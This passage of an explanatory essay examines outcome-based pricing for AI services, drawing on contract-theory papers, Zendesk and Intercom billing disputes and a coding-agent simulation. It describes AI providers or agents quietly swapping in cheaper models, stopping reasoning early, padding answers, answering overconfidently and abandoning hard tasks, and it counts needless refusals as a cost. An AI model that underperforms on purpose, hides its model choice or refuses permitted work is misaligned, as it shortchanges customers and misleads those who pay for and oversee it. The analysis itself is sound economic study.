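With a 20-cent payment, the provider earns 11 cents on average from either model, and the theory assumes it then uses the one the customer wants. The customer pays 16 cents on average for an answer that costs 5 cents to produce, and the 11-cent difference arises because the customer can't see which model the provider used.

The main result extends this to any number of models and scores, and to a customer who doesn't know the provider's costs. The customer needs only an upper limit, *b*, on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. Saig and colleagues proved that the best payment rule is then a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. To keep the largest possible payment low, the customer should use the test with the lowest total error, *R*, and pay

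largest payment = *b* / (1 − *R*)

*R* is the chance that a cheap model passes plus the chance that the good model fails. In the example, *R* is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and *b* is 4 cents, which gives 20 cents again. With several cheaper models, *R* is this sum for the cheaper model that is hardest to tell apart from the best model.

Awkwardly, the formula requires a higher payment when the two models' pass rates are closer. If the cheap model passed 75% of the time, the payment would rise to 80 cents, because the test results would barely distinguish the two models. Saig and colleagues found this pattern with three open models on two sets of programming problems. The easier set needed higher payments because the models' scores were closer.

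When an AI judge scored conversations from 1 to 10, the payment rule with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst score, a bonus for the best and a standard fee for every score in between. Under the rule that minimised the average payment instead, not knowing the provider's costs raised that average by 15%.

Fin's price is a simple rule of this kind that treats a customer's silence as success. Suppose a better model would raise Fin's share of correct answers from 70% to 80%. If customers went silent after every correct answer and no wrong ones, Intercom would gain 9.9 cents per conversation and could spend up to that much on the better model. But if half the people who get a wrong answer also leave quietly, the share of paid conversations rises only from 85% to 90%, so the better model is worth about 5 cents per conversation and Intercom has less reason to use it.

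Paying for results can also bring back the incentive to pad answers, if the contract uses length to decide which ones to check. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a contract that saves on checking by sending only answers shorter than 250 tokens to an expensive evaluator. These earn 47 cents if the evaluator approves them, while answers of at least 250 tokens earn 3 cents without inspection. This left the customer 14% better off than the best simpler contract, which paid by length alone. The length test worked because better models happened to write longer answers. If providers could pad, they would gain by stretching a bad short answer to 250 tokens whenever the evaluator had less than about a 6% chance of approving it.

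### Hidden effort and early exits

A provider can also economise on reasoning. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a customer who pays a share, *α*, of the answer's value and sees neither the model nor the number of tokens. Quality rises with the number of tokens, *x*, and then levels off:

quality = *M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*))

*M* is the best quality the model can reach, and *k* is how quickly it gets there. The provider adds tokens until its share of the improvement from one more would not cover that token's cost, so it has no reason to pad the answer.

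The provider does have a reason to stop too soon, since it bears all of the cost and receives only part of the value. If it would use a model only for a share above 4%, the customer's best offer under Sreenivas and Larson's formulas is the square root of 0.04, or 20%. At that share, the provider uses half as many tokens as would be best for the two combined, and quality reaches 80% of the model's maximum instead of 96%. A larger share can also lead the provider to switch to a better model, so the customer may gain by offering more.

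Paying per success has another weakness when the customer stops after the first success. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that the provider then receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lowest cost per success. On one set of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much per attempt, and therefore about 2.8 times as much per success. A customer who had asked for Opus would be more likely to get Sonnet and to lose time on extra failed attempts.

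Velasevic and colleagues' solution is a running score, much like the one in the token audit described earlier. The score rises after results below the promised quality and falls after results above it. Whenever the customer leaves, the provider receives a fixed sum if the score is below a threshold and nothing otherwise. With a threshold of 20, a provider that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of going unpaid. Few buyers of AI services have the bargaining power to impose such terms.

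### How paying for results goes wrong

The documented disputes are mostly about whether a conversation counts as resolved when nobody replies. Under rules that Zendesk introduced in 2024, a business could pay for some automatic email replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor the staff replied for 72 hours.

On Zendesk's support site, a business with 14 support staff reported about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false, against an allowance of 210. It expected to pay over $10,000 more a year for a bot it hadn't changed. Another customer objected that an after-hours message linking to a contact form counted as a resolution. A moderator suggested setting up the message as a transfer to staff instead. In a 2025 Zendesk thread, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a customer pointed out that the help article didn't define a resolution for a new email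 agent. An employee supplied the definition and promised to update the article.

The business with 1,300 resolutions wanted Zendesk to count only conversations in which the customer clicks to confirm. That would remove the false resolutions, but many satisfied customers never click. If only one in five did, Zendesk would have to charge five times as much per resolution to earn the same amount. Its 2026 rules are a reasonable compromise, though a model can't verify from a transcript that the refund arrived. Zendesk's published success rate includes conversations that failed the check, according to eesel AI's *Zendesk AI agent resolution rate*, while its bills leave them out.

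Fin's sales prices give Intercom a different incentive, to approve potential buyers. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential buyer meets the business's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that the buyer doesn't, so Intercom earns about ten times as much from an approval. The problem is limited because the business writes the criteria, but it remains because Fin applies them.

There is much less evidence that result pricing makes agents overconfident, but the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a wrong answer about the shoes costs the shop $20 in refunds and lost goodwill. Handing the question to a person costs $3, and an answer from Fin costs 99 cents plus the risk of that $20. The shop would want Fin to answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin answers and the customer leaves, but nothing from an ordinary handover, so in the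 short term it benefits from having Fin answer however unsure Fin is. At worst, the customer comes back and Intercom reverses the charge. A clarifying question is also risky for Intercom, because it earns nothing if the customer doesn't reply.

The shop could correct this with a penalty. If Intercom refunded the fee and paid the shop $9 for each wrong answer, it would lose money on average by answering when it was less than about 90% confident. But the shop has to find the errors. If it caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to be about $98 to have the same effect, and few sellers would sign such a contract.

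Without penalties, the main restraint is the fear of losing the shop's business. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models competing AI agents that choose both a model and how carefully to check its answers. Checking can be worthwhile for these agents because they risk losing future income. In the shoe example, this works only if the shop traces a lost customer to a wrong answer that nobody complained about.

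A provider paid by results may also give up on hard cases, since Fin earns the same 99 cents for a password reset as for an hour-long billing dispute. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated something similar. They had AI models play employees who supervised a coding agent, and told them either to keep it working or to get a correct result at the lowest cost. These are the results on a set of software repairs:

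| | Keep working | Correct result at lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |
| Easy tasks solved | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium tasks solved | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard tasks solved | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| All tasks solved | 48.8% | 48.2% |

The overall success rate hardly changed, but the agent solved far fewer of the hard tasks. The simulated employees followed instructions and earned no money, so the experiment shows how this kind of thrift affects the work, but not whether a payment scheme would cause that thrift.

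### Smaller remedies

Most AI work has no result as easy to record as a closed support case. Providers and customers can still fix parts of the problem while keeping token prices:

| Remedy | Needless refusals | Hedging | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free false positives | Gives the provider a reason to reduce them | No effect | No effect |
| Itemised bills | Reveal the cost | No effect | Reveal the cost, including hidden reasoning |
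| Spending caps | Limit the loss | Can cut off a useful warning | Limit the loss |
| Independent audits | Can measure them | Can measure whether hedges match errors | Can detect padding |
| Published tokens per task | Little effect | No effect | Rewards efficient models |

The most direct remedy for refusals is not to charge users for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic already offers a version of this for some kinds of block. The drawback is that attackers also get free attempts.

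An itemised bill would list refused requests, hidden reasoning and visible text separately. A developer who saw that 90% of a bill went on reasoning would know which setting to change, but not whether the reasoning was necessary. Fin provides similar detail about results by letting a business open each conversation it paid for and check what happened.

Spending caps protect customers from unexpected bills but don't improve the answers. Fin lets businesses set a hard limit. Zendesk's 2024 rules let businesses pause the agent when their allowance ran out, but by default it kept running and they paid for the excess. A tight cap can also waste money, as it did in Smékal's experiment.

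Audits are the only remedy in the table that could cover all three problems. The audits described earlier check for false token counts and padding. An auditor could also review a random sample of blocked requests and compare how often a model hedges its right and wrong answers. But somebody has to pay for that work, and an auditor who depends on the provider's records can miss what the provider leaves out.

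Publishing the number of tokens used per task is easier, because researchers already collect these counts when they test models. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, estimates the cost of each attempt from the recorded tokens and the list prices on a stated date. It leaves out retries that the researchers couldn't observe, and some token counts are missing for two of the models. Even so, an estimate like this helps a buyer more than a price per million tokens.

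But if buyers chose models by this figure alone, providers would gain by making their models give up early. Buyers also need to see the success rate beside each cost, with hard tasks listed separately. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the overall averages would have shown a saving of more than half at almost no loss.
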